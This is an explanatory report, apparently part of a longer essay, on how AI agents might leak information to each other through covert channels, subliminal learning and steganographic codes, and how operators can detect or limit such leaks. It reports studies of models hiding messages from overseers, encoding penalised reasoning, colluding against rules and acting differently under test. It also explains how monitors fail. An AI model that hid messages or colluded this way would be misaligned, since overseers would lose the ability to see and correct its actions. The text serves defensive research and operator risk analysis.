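| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
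|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All five results were well above chance. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far larger with one. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

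Under another training method, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Same-model pairs trained this way no longer did better on average than other pairs. Developers increasingly use this method to finish training their models, so an operator shouldn't assume that models from different families are safe from each other.

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and in Pythia these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. A monitor could detect that part by comparing the frequencies with those of an unbiased model. In the OLMo models, the frequencies accounted for only 5% to 36% of the effect, so most of the signal was in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

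Subliminal learning has limits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, giving the teacher model an instruction, worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Nature Asia, in its notice of the *Nature* paper, says that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

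It would also be a very slow way to leak a contract. Picking one animal out of ten conveys 3.3 bits, and the students in Feng and colleagues' main experiment trained on 25,800 lists. The greater risk is that an agent's general leanings spread to other agents. For example, the company might train a new website agent on the contracts agent's old notes, after deleting every note that names a customer. If both agents come from the same base model, the new agent could still acquire a preference that nobody knew the contracts agent had.

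In a variant called phantom transfer, the training data is ordinary written answers instead of numbers, and the trait can pass between model families quite easily. Feng and colleagues review later work that traces the transfer to faint hints in the text, which people and models can often find by reading it. An operator who suspects this should read the data as well as run statistical tests on it.

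### Codes that arise in training

The student in these experiments changes because it trains on the teacher's output. Two colluding agents instead have to write and read hidden messages while they work. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defined secret collusion as agents coordinating against their designer's rules and using steganography to conceal it. The paper also explained how training could produce such collusion without anyone intending to deceive.

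Suppose an agent earns 10 points for bidding honestly in an auction and 15 for colluding, but loses 8 if a monitor notices the collusion. Open collusion then earns 7 points, which is less than honest bidding. If the monitor catches hidden collusion with probability p, hidden collusion earns 15 − 8p on average, so training that rewards points will favour it over honest bidding when p is below 5/8. A heavy penalty combined with a weak monitor may be the worst arrangement. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would earn 12 points, so the agents would still collude but would have less reason to hide it.

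Mathew and colleagues created this kind of pressure in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025). According to Dineen and colleagues, the study produced collusion both by training the models' weights and by leaving the weights unchanged while separate models studied batches of labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that one-bit codes that had developed against a rewriter could still be read over 90% of the time. The researchers chose the rewards but did not have to supply the code.

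A single model can develop a code that it both writes and reads. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) penalised models for certain content in their written reasoning. The models learned to encode that content instead, and still used it to do the task. When the same training shapes both the writing and the reading, encoding and decoding can develop together.

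*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) disputes that this was steganography, because the models avoided the penalised words but their reasoning remained legible. The paper's own experiments distinguish hiding a message the model already has from hidden reasoning, in which the model works through a problem step by step inside text that seems to be about something else.

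Researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to record a series of bits in the formatting of its answers to maths questions. The reward rose with the number of bits it recorded correctly and fell if a monitoring model found the answer suspicious. When the prompt contained the bits, the model learned to hide them almost perfectly in about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate each bit from the one before, it got only 69% right after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first bit right, but its accuracy was close to chance from the third onwards, which suggests that it was not using the hidden bits to calculate the next ones.

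By contrast, the model learned hidden reasoning in about 20 steps when the visible task was to try out ways of packing a bag. Each attempt involves arbitrary choices about which items to include, which leave plenty of room for a code. A larger model learned hidden reasoning even when the reward depended only on the final answer, although the prompt had described the encoding.

Hidden reasoning is difficult for models, which is reassuring when people want to read a single model's reasoning. It is much less reassuring for two agents, because the contracts agent already has the customer's name and only needs to hide it. *StegoBench* tested 18 published ways of hiding information in text and likewise found that models could learn the ones that work by choosing individual tokens.

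### Conventions that nobody discussed

A sender that can hide a message still needs a receiver that knows the code. Schulz and colleagues gave the receiver the code in their experiments. Whether two agents could settle on a code without discussing it depends on what they share that would help them coordinate.

In simple cases, people can coordinate without communicating. Two strangers offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. Economists call such obvious choices focal points, or Schelling points.

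Copies of one model have an advantage here that follows from simple probability. Suppose a model has to choose one of four codes and picks them with probabilities p₁ to p₄. Two copies that receive the same prompt and choose independently will match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

If a model chooses among four codes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, two copies of it match 42% of the time. If the model is instead paired with one that prefers the second code, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, they match only 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. If the software always takes the most likely option, two copies of the same model match every time. The copies agree because the same training gave them the same preferences, not because anyone planted a code in them.

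In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When asked to coordinate, a group of the stronger open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Groups of models from a single family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups.

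More reasoning did not help the models match each other's choices, and sometimes made matching worse. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item on the list, which doesn't help if the other player's list is in a different order. Two copies of a model may therefore fail to match because their scaffolds list the same options in different orders.

Agreeing on a full code is harder than agreeing on one answer. In Motwani and colleagues' early tests, two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16%. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, 2026) found that agents acting independently often chose the same broad kind of scheme but seldom the exact same one.

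These rates are less reassuring for a company that runs many agents. If 1,000 separate pairs each had a 16% chance of matching, about 160 would match on average. Still, a sender that gets no response can't tell whether its own pair is one of them.

Agents that interact repeatedly don't need to match on the first attempt. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a game in which two at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games but did not know it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that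 studies consistently find this, and that the outcome depends on the type of model.

The experiment shows that testing agents one at a time can miss a convention that they will adopt together. Some models had no measurable preference among the letters on the first move, yet groups of them settled on certain letters much more often than on others. With only two letters, the preference appeared by an agent's third game. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter, and once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. A few compromised agents might therefore be able to spread a code to others that had never had one. The experiment doesn't show that agents would invent a secret code, because they were trying to match and their letters concealed nothing.

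In Dineen and colleagues' study, the agents similarly developed their hidden codes by practising together. Schroeder de Witt cites proofs that capable agents need not share a secret in advance if their messages contain enough randomness.

### Ability, inclination and use

Most of this evidence concerns what models can do. An operator also needs to know whether agents would hide messages without being asked, and whether any have done so in real work.

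Models have become better at hiding messages since Motwani and colleagues tested them. In those tests, GPT-4 agents got a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time. Without tools, GPT-4 could encode and decode text in Base64, a standard format, 92% of the time, but it could not carry out real encryption. Motwani and colleagues concluded that ordinary monitoring would probably be enough for models at the time. *The steganographic potentials of language models* later reported that commercial models, when asked to, passed hidden messages that could contain 24 bits with up to 65% accuracy. Smaller open models reached 60% after training, with four-bit messages.

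A model may score low on such a test because it refused rather than because it couldn't do the task. *NEST*, which covers hidden reasoning in 34 models, therefore records refusals separately from whether the model encoded the information correctly, evaded the monitor and solved the hidden problem. Otherwise, an operator might conclude that a model is incapable when a different prompt would have changed its answer.

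**Inclination** is harder to measure, because an agent that colludes when told to shows only that it follows instructions. Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 inside information about companies and told it not to share that information. GPT-4 refused to give a user advice based on the information until the prompt supplied something that the model and the user knew but the overseer supposedly didn't. It then based a code on this shared knowledge and used it to pass on the information. The demonstration relied on that hint and does not estimate how often agents would collude this way.

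*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents are inclined to collude. It offers agents in two games a secret tool that would give them an unfair advantage and measures whether they adopt it. *Colosseum*, which also looks for unprompted collusion, warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If they behave better in tests, the results will understate that inclination.

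Agents have clearly used a channel outside such experiments at least once, when OpenAI agents improvised a message board in July 2026. People had not planted it, so the assumption that people must plant the channel has already failed in practice. But the messages were in plain view, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents hide messages in ordinary text.

Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. They offered three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on written reasoning, models have limited control over it, and hiding reasoning is hard to learn. The first could change quickly if developers began to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

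### What testing and examination can add

Access to the agents themselves gives an operator a large advantage over the evaluators of the 1980s. The operator can train them not to collude, run them thousands of times under controlled conditions and, if it has the weights, monitor their internal activity.

Denamganaï's test looks for codes hidden in the wording of messages between agents. A monitor takes a prompt that an agent received during real work, rewords another agent's message in it without changing the message's meaning, and runs the agent again. If the original wording contained a code, the intended receiver should act differently. The monitor then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the receiver's model that has the public history but none of the receiver's private instructions or memory. Rewording an ordinary message should affect both about equally.

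The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each action. For example, if rewording a message changes a seller's chance of holding its price from 90% to 40% and its chance of cutting the price from 10% to 60%, the distance is 0.5. The score is the receiver's distance minus the outsider's.

Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market, with ten runs per condition. In some runs, two sellers had private instructions for a code in which the first letter of a message meant "hold" or "lower". The score was 0.59 when they used only this code and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the conditions without it. A monitor that read only the sending seller's messages found nothing in any of the 50 markets.

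This result also shows that the outsider could not read an arbitrary code despite having the same weights. But every copy might react to a code that grew out of the model's own associations. The receiver and the outsider would then change their actions together, and the score would be close to zero. An operator could repeat the test with an outsider from another family, but such a model might react differently to a rewording for reasons unrelated to any code. The test also assumes that the colluders don't know about it, and it can't detect codes carried by meaning.

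Training is less dependable as a remedy. Penalising only the collusion that the operator detects gives agents an incentive to hide it, as Motwani and colleagues described. They also argue that training hidden messages out of two agents is generally impractical when the agents' shared knowledge is large or unknown, because the trainer can't list every form a message could take.

Testing can fail when conditions differ slightly from those of real use. In a study of subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation) called the student ChatGPT. When the test used the same prompt, up to 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With an empty prompt, 13.0% did, not far above the 8.9% measured before training. With a prompt that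 called the student Qwen, only 0.9% did. An evaluator who used only the empty prompt or the Qwen prompt would have considered the student normal.

Test results also depend on the questions asked. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked to tell a short story. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing with everyday requests as well as direct questions.

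Schroeder de Witt argues that better models help colluders more than monitors, because agents that can obfuscate their messages and authenticate one another can defeat monitors that interpret messages or pose as collaborators. This is a reasonable warning about tests that depend on outwitting the agents, but nobody has measured which side gains more. The warning is also much less relevant where a fixed format already limits what an agent can send.

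### When an evaluation expires

The evaluation of a trusted system covered a particular version, and its developers knew which lines of code they had changed since. A company that runs AI agents may replace the model several times a year, and retraining can change any of the weights. The provider of a hosted model may also update it without changing its name. Dineen and colleagues caution that their results may vary for this reason.

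Retraining can invalidate any result that came from observing the models, including the rate at which an honest agent writes "Hello", a detector's threshold, and a finding that two agents failed to communicate. It does not affect a shared resource matrix or a capacity bound derived by counting possible messages, as long as the scaffold stays the same.

Tang and colleagues saved copies of a Pythia model at many points in one training run and tried each as teacher and as student. For much of training, a preference hardly passed between a teacher and a student from the same point. Then transfer rose sharply, at a time that differed from model to model. An evaluation shortly before the rise would have found almost no transfer.

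The abilities to send and receive also developed separately. Numbers from a teacher based on the copy at 85,000 steps had more effect on later copies than on a student from the same point, which suggests that the early student's ability to receive limited the effect. A new receiver can therefore open a channel from an unchanged sender. If a company uses five models and any of them may send messages to any other or to a copy of itself, there are 25 combinations of sender and receiver, and replacing one model creates nine untested combinations.

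Tang and colleagues could predict how much of a preference would pass between the saved copies by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student, with a correction for how close together in training the two were. This explained 90% to 97% of the variation in combinations held back from the calculation. If hidden messages between agents followed the same pattern, an operator could test each new model with a few partners and estimate the rest. It is far from certain that they would, because the experiments used small models and simple preferences, and a copy's strength as a sender or receiver could depend on the preference.

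An agent's behavior can also change without retraining. Nief and colleagues' student behaved differently as soon as its system prompt changed, and the agents in Ashery and colleagues' game developed a shared preference from a few remembered rounds. An operator should therefore repeat its tests after changing the system prompt, and test agents with the memories they have built up at work as well as fresh copies. Clearing those memories between tasks would keep the agents closer to the versions the operator tested, but they would also lose anything useful they had learned about the job.

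## How much leakage is acceptable

Even if an operator separates its agents' resources, fixes their schedules and makes them use forms, the agents can usually still leak something. An agent can hide 13.5 bits in the deadline form alone. Whether that is too much depends on what those bits could reveal and what someone could do with them.

### The 1985 thresholds

The US Department of Defense suggested three limits in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*:

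| Bits per second | Advice |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | The rate is high, and a system with sensitive data should not have such a channel |
| Below 1 | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 0.1 | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, wherever possible |

The figure of 100 bits per second came from computer terminals, many of which ran at about that speed. The department thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. The figure of 1 bit per second was a compromise between security and performance. Systems that handled several security levels had slow channels deep in their design, and slowing them further often slowed legitimate work too. Auditing did not slow legitimate work in this way, so the department could ask for it on even slower channels.

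According to Millen, these limits were only guidelines and kept changing. By 1999, few of the teletypes on which the first figure was based remained, and some nearly unavoidable hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second.

None of the department's reasons concerned the value of the data. Gligor found no specific policy behind the two lower figures, and recommended that the officials who approved each system set its limits after analysing the threats to it. Two of his examples show how widely those limits could differ.

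In one of Gligor's examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image every three and a half minutes, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. Gligor considered this rate tolerable, and an auditor would probably notice a channel in use for that long. In the other example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the limit for the images.

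The reasoning about the images holds only if they are all about equally valuable. If only one shows something secret, the attacker can ignore the other 9,999 and leak that one in three and a half minutes.

Gligor also considered who could receive the leaked information and how easily an attacker could use the channel. Thousands of bits per second might be acceptable on a system where information could leak only from Top Secret to Secret. An attacker might prefer a noisy channel to a noiseless one because auditors would find the noisy one harder to detect.

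### What became of the requirement

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, later replaced the TCSEC. Under *Part 3* (1999), developers had to search for covert channels, estimate the capacity of each and describe the worst way someone could exploit it. The standard set no numerical limit on capacity. Evaluators had to confirm that the results were consistent with the product's own stated requirements and test selected parts of the analysis.

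The rule covered only products that enforced a policy on information flow, and only at the top three of seven assurance levels. Level 5 required an informal search for covert channels, and levels 6 and 7 required a systematic one. The standard also defined an exhaustive search, but no level required it. According to the *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update* of June 2005, the next version would drop the separate requirement and make covert channels part of a general vulnerability analysis.

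The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still includes covert channel analysis in its catalogue of security controls, but CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that it is in none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An optional addition, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, requires organisations to reduce each channel's bandwidth to a value they define. A company that runs AI agents would therefore have to choose its own limit.

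### What a rate limit protects

The same rate can be harmless for one secret and useless as protection for another. This table gives the time a channel would need to leak four kinds of secret at each of the 1985 thresholds:

| Secret | Bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
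| An encryption key | 128 | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| A satellite image | 2.1 million | 6 hours | 24 days | 8 months |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

A limit of one bit per second protects the weights for any practical purpose but hardly protects the key. The attacker may not need to leak all 128 bits of the key, which would take about two minutes. After 88 seconds only 40 bits are unknown, and a computer that tests a billion keys per second could try every remaining possibility in about 18 minutes.

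The company could change the key every minute. At most 60 bits of each key would then leak, and the same computer would need more than 9,000 years to try every value of the other 68. But this works only for secrets that someone can replace, which excludes facts such as a customer's medical diagnosis.

Per-task limits have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the earlier example, the contracts agent could leak about 350 bits per task through its forms, the job queue and the package cache. At that rate, it would need 23 billion tasks to leak a terabyte, but only one to leak two encryption keys or the answers to 350 yes-or-no questions about the company's customers.

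### Why capacity can mislead about short messages

The package cache in the earlier example could leak an encryption key even though its capacity, a long-run average, is zero. Moskowitz and Kang mention a simpler channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first clock tick and only noise after that. A scaffold that let two agents talk freely during startup and then isolated them permanently would have the same flaw.

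Moskowitz and Kang proposed the small message criterion in 1994 to deal with leaks of short messages. It specifies the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. For example, a rule might be that nobody should be able to leak a 10-bit message within a week with 90% fidelity. The rule could be stricter for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang intended the criterion to supplement a limit on capacity, which is still the right measure for long files.

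Another of their examples shows how the two measures differ. A low-level program requests a database update, which succeeds only if every higher-level user votes for it. The program receives the result but not the individual votes. One higher-level user can therefore signal a 1 by voting no and a 0 by voting yes. The system can disrupt the signal by making other users vote no at random, so that a 0 often looks like a 1.

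If there are 13 other users and each votes no 20% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from one bit per vote to about 0.03. But the low-level program may need only one bit, and it can keep attempting the update while the sender repeats the same vote. A single successful update proves that the sender is voting yes. If the sender is voting yes, the chance that 82 updates in a row will fail is less than 1%, so 82 straight failures are fairly strong evidence that the sender is voting no.

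If each vote takes a second, this channel is well below the 0.1 bits per second at which the Department of Defense wanted auditing, yet it leaks a yes-or-no secret in under 90 seconds. The protection also slows honest updates. If all 15 voters sometimes voted no at random, an honest update would need 28 attempts on average instead of one.

Calculated from capacity alone, the time to send one bit is about 34 seconds instead of 82, because capacity assumes efficient codes that work only for long messages. Capacity can therefore overstate the danger of a short message as well as understate it.

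Accuracy matters more for some secrets than others. If each bit of a 128-bit key arrives correctly 99% of the time, the whole key arrives intact only 28% of the time, although an attacker could fix one or two wrong bits by trial and error. But for a rival who wants to know whether a customer is unhappy, an answer that is right 75% of the time may be almost as useful as a certain one.

### The strategic confinement argument

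In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that a correct limit on leaked bits may not limit the harm from the leak. He distinguishes an information-theoretic guarantee, which limits how many bits the receiver can recover, from a harm-theoretic guarantee, which limits the worst damage the data's owner can suffer.

He starts from Lampson's bill and supposes that an old proprietary program produces it. The customer cannot inspect, run or replace this program, and can tell only whether a bill looks roughly right. The customer's one remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills. The argument that this does not limit harm has four premises:

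1. Some capacity remains, because reducing it to zero would make the channel useless.
2. The sender and receiver are strategic, so they can reason about what to signal and what a signal means.
3. Some fact about the data is both short and damaging, such as whether a borrower is likely to default.
4. The two share enough knowledge of the world to recognise that this is the fact worth sending, without using any of the channel's capacity to agree on it.

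If all four are true, the sender can use all the remaining capacity to transmit that one fact. In the extreme case, a single bit can cause the worst outcome.

One objection is that relying on shared knowledge is only compression, since the knowledge works like a codebook that both sides already have, and capacity limits already allow for every possible code. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the limits remain correct, but he worries that the sender chooses what to keep when it compresses, and can choose whatever does the most damage.

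The second premise is less of a change from the 1980s than he suggests. He writes that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than some arbitrary part of a record. That is true of accidental leaks, but evaluators worried about Trojan horses, which, as Millen noted, had to locate sensitive data before leaking it. A Trojan horse's programmer could easily have written it to look for credit scores. The difference is that the programmer had to know in advance what to look for, while an AI agent can read an unfamiliar contract and work out which clause would hurt the company most if leaked.

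### When a limit on bits still limits harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would let a security argument move from a limit on bits to a limit on harm:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the two parties lack the shared knowledge to recognise the same damaging fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

An operator would struggle to show that an agent is not strategic, because nobody can read this from a model's weights and a test covers only the situations it includes. Showing that two agents lack shared knowledge is probably even harder. Using models from different families might stop them from settling on the same code, but any competent model that reads a contract can still see that a customer's plan to leave is important.

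The condition on capacity is the most practical. When harm depends on a large amount of data, as with a customer database or model weights, ordinary limits meet it easily. But for a yes-or-no fact, having slightly less capacity than the fact's entropy is not enough. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so that its entropy is one bit. The table shows how often a receiver could guess correctly if the channel leaked less than that in total:

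| Total leak (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 56% |

A leak of half a bit satisfies Schroeder de Witt's condition as worded, but the receiver can still be right 89% of the time. For small leaks, halving the receiver's advantage over chance means cutting the leak to about a quarter. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses a stricter version, in which the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. He concludes that in such cases the operator has to remove the channel rather than reduce it. The table supports this conclusion. Even when software fills in the date and team on the deadline form, the agent can still send two bits, 200 times the 0.01 bits in the last row.

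### Leakage weighted by gain

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already knew leakage and harm could diverge. In quantitative information flow, they measure a leak by how much it helps an adversary with a particular aim. Let x be the secret, w an action the adversary could take, and g(w, x) what the adversary gains by taking it. Without a leak, the best the adversary can expect is

V₀ = max over w of Σ P(x) g(w, x)

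where the sum covers every possible secret. After receiving a message y, the adversary can choose a different action for each message, so the expected gain is

V₁ = Σ P(y) [max over w of Σ P(x | y) g(w, x)]

The outer sum covers every possible message, and V₁ − V₀ is the value of the leak.

Suppose a rival is considering an offer to one of the company's customers. An offer costs $20,000 to prepare and earns $100,000 if the customer is about to leave, but nothing otherwise. One customer in ten is about to leave. Without inside information, the rival would lose an average of $10,000 per offer, so it makes none and V₀ is zero. If the contracts agent leaks which customers are about to leave, the rival makes offers only to them. It gains $80,000 from one customer in ten, so V₁ is $8,000 per customer.

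The leaked fact has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. A random 64-bit account number contains 136 times as much information but would be useless to this rival.

The same calculation can show that a leak is harmless. If noise flips the signal with probability f, the expected gain falls to $8,000 − $26,000f. At 31% noise the gain is negative, so the rival would ignore the signal, even though the channel still has a capacity of about 0.11 bits per use. But if the agent can send the signal three times, with independent noise each time, the rival can follow the majority and expect to gain more than $2,000. An operator who relies on noise therefore also has to limit how often the agent can repeat a signal.

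A limit on bits does limit gain if acting on a wrong guess never costs the adversary anything. Suppose a message has M possible values. An adversary who never receives it can pick one of the values at random and act as if it had arrived. That guess is right one time in M and does no harm otherwise, so the adversary can expect at least 1/M of the gain from the real message. In other words,

V₁ ≤ M × V₀

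One bit can at most double the adversary's expected gain, whichever fact the sender chooses to leak. For example, if the adversary has one guess at a password with a million equally likely values, one leaked bit raises the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million.

This bound does not protect the company from its rival, because a wasted offer costs $20,000. One bit can raise the rival's gain from nothing to $8,000 per customer. Collusion often has the same structure. A supplier that bids high on its own will probably lose the contract, but a signal from a competitor can make a high bid worthwhile. The strategic confinement argument is strongest in cases like these, where acting without information is too risky.

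Much of the argument therefore already existed. Moskowitz and Kang had shown that a short message can matter even when capacity is low, and quantitative information flow explains why some bits are worth more than others. Schroeder de Witt says he adds a new interpretation of confinement, not a new theory of communication. In the existing theory, an analyst decides which gains to consider, whereas his agents choose which fact to leak. An analyst can calculate the worst case over a list of damaging facts, but can't list every such fact in contracts the agent hasn't read yet.

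### Whether the receiver can act on one bit

A bit is useful only to a receiver that knows which question it answers and which signal means yes. The fourth premise covers only the question. If both agents have settled on "Is this customer about to leave?" but the website agent doesn't know whether "Hello" means yes or no, it learns nothing from the greeting. Tests of unspoken conventions suggest that models often agree on an obvious choice but rarely on an exact code until they have practised together.

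That makes the first bit harder to send than the argument implies, though the receiver can understand some signals without a prior agreement about what they mean. For example, if the contracts agent's notes about one customer sound worried, the website agent may correctly guess that something is wrong.

For a leak to cause harm, the receiver must also be able to do something harmful with it. The website agent only writes public pages, so it can't make the customer an offer, but it could pass the bit to the rival by changing the wording of a page the rival reads. To know what one bit could do, an operator must therefore trace it to everyone it might reach.

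Bidding agents that can settle on high prices without communicating don't need the bit. It is more useful when the best action changes from day to day, for example when two agents will rig an auction only if both know that no other supplier plans to bid. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibria, in which a mediator coordinates players by privately recommending an action to each.

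Two sides can use a single bit to choose between plans they already share, but not to describe a new one. A rival that wanted to copy the company's product would need the design, which might take millions of bits. Ordinary capacity limits still protect against that kind of harm.

### Limiting actions instead of messages

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers need to consider what agents could achieve together using whatever communication remains, and limit the worst result. Suppose a company lets its bidding agent move a price by at most 2% from a figure that ordinary software calculates. On a contract worth $1 million, collusion can shift the bid by no more than $20,000. This limit holds whatever the agent has learned from other agents, and the company does not have to find the channel or understand the code. If the company knew only that each message can hide at most 13.5 bits, it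 could not work out how much money it might lose.

Restricting an agent's actions can also limit leaks, because actions carry information. A bidding agent that can choose any whole-dollar price within 2% of $1 million has 40,001 options, so its bid can convey up to 15.3 bits. If it must bid in steps of $5,000, it has nine options and can convey at most 3.2 bits.

Like limits on messages, these limits can make an agent less useful. An honest agent could not respond properly if the price of steel rose by 10% overnight, so a person would have to approve exceptions. A limit of $20,000 per auction also allows $10 million of damage over 500 auctions, so the company may also need a limit on the total.

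Watching for harmful effects is less restrictive than preventing them, but Schroeder de Witt points out that it helps only if someone can see the effects in time. An operator could reverse a suspicious change to a website within minutes but might not be able to withdraw a winning bid.

Action limits help much less when disclosure itself is the harm. If a patient's diagnosis reaches an employer, the hospital that ran the agents can't control what the employer does next. The hospital has to restrict what the agents can send, or keep the diagnosis from any agent that doesn't need it. Similarly, the contracts agent can report deadlines from a copy of each contract that omits the cancellation clauses. It could still try to guess whether a customer is about to leave, but it would have less information to use.

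Delay can also make a leaked bit worthless when the secret is short-lived. If the contracts agent's notes could help someone rig an auction, the scaffold can hold them until the bidding closes. This uses the time element of Moskowitz and Kang's criterion, and it works even if the operator doesn't know which fact the agent would leak. Delay does not help with a diagnosis, which may be just as damaging a year later.

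Schroeder de Witt favours giving agents better incentives and controlling what they know in common, which he calls epistemic engineering. He admits it is far from clear what tools could control shared knowledge. Until such tools exist, an operator can at least calculate what its agents could do with one well-chosen bit. If the result is unacceptable, the operator can restrict the agents' actions or withhold the fact the bit would convey.
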